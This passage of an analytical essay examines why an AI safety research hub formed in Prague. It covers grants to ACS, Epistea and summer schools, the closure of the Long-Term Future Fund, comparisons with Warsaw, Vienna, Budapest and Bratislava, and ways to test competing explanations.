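Matching money is a promise to add to what other donors give, so ACS may not have received all of it. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* lists the 2025 figure as a single sum of $706,000, which can make all of it seem certain.

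The Long-Term Future Fund, which was part of the grantmaking organisation EA Funds, paid for summer schools. Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School* lists a $110,000 grant for the 2022 school, planned for 150 participants, or about $730 a place. The fund gave $115,000 for the 2025 school, planned for 120, or about $960 a place. Longterm Wiki also lists at least $209,000 in smaller grants to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism between 2021 and 2023, for uses including salaries, a short introductory book in Czech and a mindfulness course.

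Even more money went to camps. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $1,436,000 and $500,000 to FABRIC, a Czechia-based organiser of camps for talented teenagers and young adults. Together with the earlier grant to the rationality workshop, this comes to about $2.4 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for ACS, excluding matching. Research grants therefore make up about half of the foreign money that has gone to this network.

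There is decent evidence that one event led to another. The team behind the effective altruism conference created the Prague Fall Season, which filled the new house, and PIBBSS brought its fellows there the following summer. Each time, the organisers could reuse staff, contacts and rooms.

Experience seems to have made events easier to organise but not much easier to fund. When Epistea announced the 2023 season, it was still looking for money for salaries, travel and stipends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $189,000 for Epistea's general work in the second half of that year, the only such grant to Epistea on its list. There is no sign of a season after 2023.

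Warsaw never had a comparable start. AI Safety Poland's main grant for local events was $4,800, while ACS began with $425,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first grant was for volunteers' meetups and the second for a research group. But nobody knows what the Polish organizers would have built with as much money as ACS had, and perhaps no one with a suitable plan asked for it.

### What it means to depend on a few donors

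ACS's grant fell by 86% between 2022 and 2023, while the fund's total giving doubled, so a lack of money doesn't explain the cut. The first grant may have been meant to last for several years, or the assessors may have preferred other applicants. The fund's independent assessors change regularly, so a group that impresses one set of them may not impress the next.

ACS survived those two years. It published its first experiments on AI bias in 2024 and "Gradual Disempowerment" at the start of 2025. This shows that a group can survive one bad funding round, but ACS may have had savings or other donors, so it may still need the fund.

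The summer school now faces a harder test because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead explained that its managers wanted to do other work, and that some of their favourite grants had become legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity they worked under. These reasons are unrelated to Prague or the quality of the school, so its organisers could lose a funder even if they did everything right.

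A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. EA Funds gave it an initial $1 million or so and expects most grants to be below $150,000, so a grant for the school would be about the right size. But the fund is mainly for early-stage projects, and the school, which began in 2018, is no longer one. The organisers could apply with a new idea, which may be good for the school or may only encourage them to present an old idea as new.

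There are also fewer donors than the number of funds suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund is sending much of its remaining money through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, whose other funders include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both men also backed ACS's 2026 grant, and Moskovitz has long been Open Philanthropy's main donor. A project that lost the confidence of both would have few other sources of funding.

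The Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw has a European award worth roughly €1.4 million a year until 2029. ACS's 2026 grant is of a similar size, but ACS has to compete for renewal, which may be one reason it advertised contracts of only one or two years. Warsaw's researchers have more security, but in return they work within a mandate that public funders could understand in advance.

Foreign donors also gave ACS the freedom to pursue work that a Czech research agency probably would not have funded in 2022, such as a theory of how companies resemble minds or an essay on how people might lose influence over several decades. But because these donors care about the world as a whole, ACS has no financial reason to be useful in the Czech Republic. This is consistent with its thin public record of advising Czech ministries. Czech Priorities, by contrast, began its forecasting with state research money.

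Dependence on existing donors may become less risky if more donors arrive. EA Funds expects far more donations from people who have become rich through AI, and thinks the field will run short of organisations before money. ACS and Epistea would be well placed to receive this funding because they already exist and know how to handle grants.

### The other four cities

The table shows what each city seems to have had. "No sign" means only that there is no public trace, which is weak evidence of absence, especially for small volunteer groups.

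| | Prague | Warsaw | Vienna | Budapest | Bratislava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal base | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Capable AI or computer science researchers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Institute suited to work on whole systems | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Organised AI safety community | yes | yes, but younger | unclear | yes, mostly courses | no sign |
| Founder back from a leading safety institute | yes | no sign | no sign | no sign | no sign |
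| House and fiscal sponsor for the field | yes | no sign | no sign | no sign | no sign |
| Large early grant from AI safety donors | yes | no sign | no sign | no sign | no sign |

EU membership and good mathematicians can't by themselves explain why the hub formed in Prague, because Vienna and Warsaw had them too. A hub might still need both. Vienna is the most informative comparison because it had the researchers, the location and the right sort of institute, but no visible hub formed there.

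Prague stands out for its founder, its infrastructure and its grants. These came together, through many of the same people, and only one of the five cities has a hub, so comparing the cities can't separate the effects of the three. For example, no name on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grant recipients points clearly to any of the other four cities. But the list doesn't show who applied, so it is unclear whether the donors overlooked these cities or nobody there asked for money.

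The hub most likely formed in Prague because its founders chose the city, and grants then allowed it to stay. Kulveit's circle was running a summer school there by 2018, before the large research grants, but needed money to turn yearly events into jobs and a building. The university and the city made a hub possible but not likely. If this account is right, the hub might have formed in Budapest had two or three people with the same contacts been Hungarian.

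Budapest comes closest to a counterexample. Gáspár and his colleagues built AI Safety Hungary and Amplify without a château, a five-floor house or a famous institute. They show that energetic founders can build a useful service for the field in another city, but their work hasn't drawn many researchers to Hungary.

### A research centre or a place to meet?

One could argue that Prague is mainly a good place for researchers from elsewhere to meet. The 2022 season drew more than 300 visitors from abroad, while ACS probably has a core of about half a dozen people. Epistea had eight staff and contractors in 2023, so the cluster employed at least as many people to host researchers as to do research.

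Prague isn't clearly ahead of its neighbours in the number of papers published, which also gives the sceptic some support. ACS members' main papers since 2023 are the one comparing language models with brains, "Free-Energy Equilibria", the study of AI bias and "Gradual Disempowerment". Four is a respectable number for such a small group, but most of these papers had several authors elsewhere. The ISTA team near Vienna has published at least three papers on a single kind of safety proof.

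Counting papers by author address somewhat understates what a meeting place contributes. The PIBBSS fellow who wrote most of a 70-page paper at Fixed Point doesn't count as a Prague researcher, but the six weeks in the house evidently helped. The count also leaves out influence, and no group in the region has done more to make people worry about a gradual loss of control.

The sceptic was largely right about 2022 and 2023, but has been less so since, because the season has stopped and ACS's funding has grown. At the salaries ACS advertised in 2025, its 2026 grant would pay five to 19 people for a year, before other costs. However, ACS was willing to place new hires in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. If most of them choose California, Prague will become less of a research centre even though ACS will be more of a research organisation.

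### How to tell which explanation is right

The clearest test would be Kulveit leaving Prague. If ACS, the summer school and the visitors stayed without him, the university and the local organisers must matter more than the table suggests. If they followed him to London, the hub depended on friendships rather than on anything specific to Prague.

Smaller departures have already happened. The first Epistea lapsed during the pandemic and resumed only when Kulveit and Kotíková wanted to revive it. Ammann now works for a British agency, and PIBBSS, which she co-founded, chose Cape Town for its first winter fellowship. Both cases suggest that projects depend on particular people, though the pandemic would have stopped Epistea's workshops in any city, and PIBBSS may have had other reasons to move.

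Losing a building seems less serious. The 2026 seminar and residency took place or were planned at Hostačov, over an hour from Fixed Point, so organisers can bring people to the area without having a building in Prague. The effect of losing a funder should become clearer in 2027, when the summer school needs about $115,000 from another source. If the school finds the money, that would suggest its reputation can attract funding, but if it closes, Prague's role probably depended heavily on early grants.

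A donor could learn more about why the hub formed in Prague by funding a second attempt than by waiting. The donor could give someone with a good plan for Warsaw or Budapest the same funding ACS received in 2022, and a few years to use it. If a hub formed there, it would show that Prague's main advantage was being funded first. If the money ran out and the researchers went back to Berkeley, the founders would look more important, although one failure could also be bad luck.
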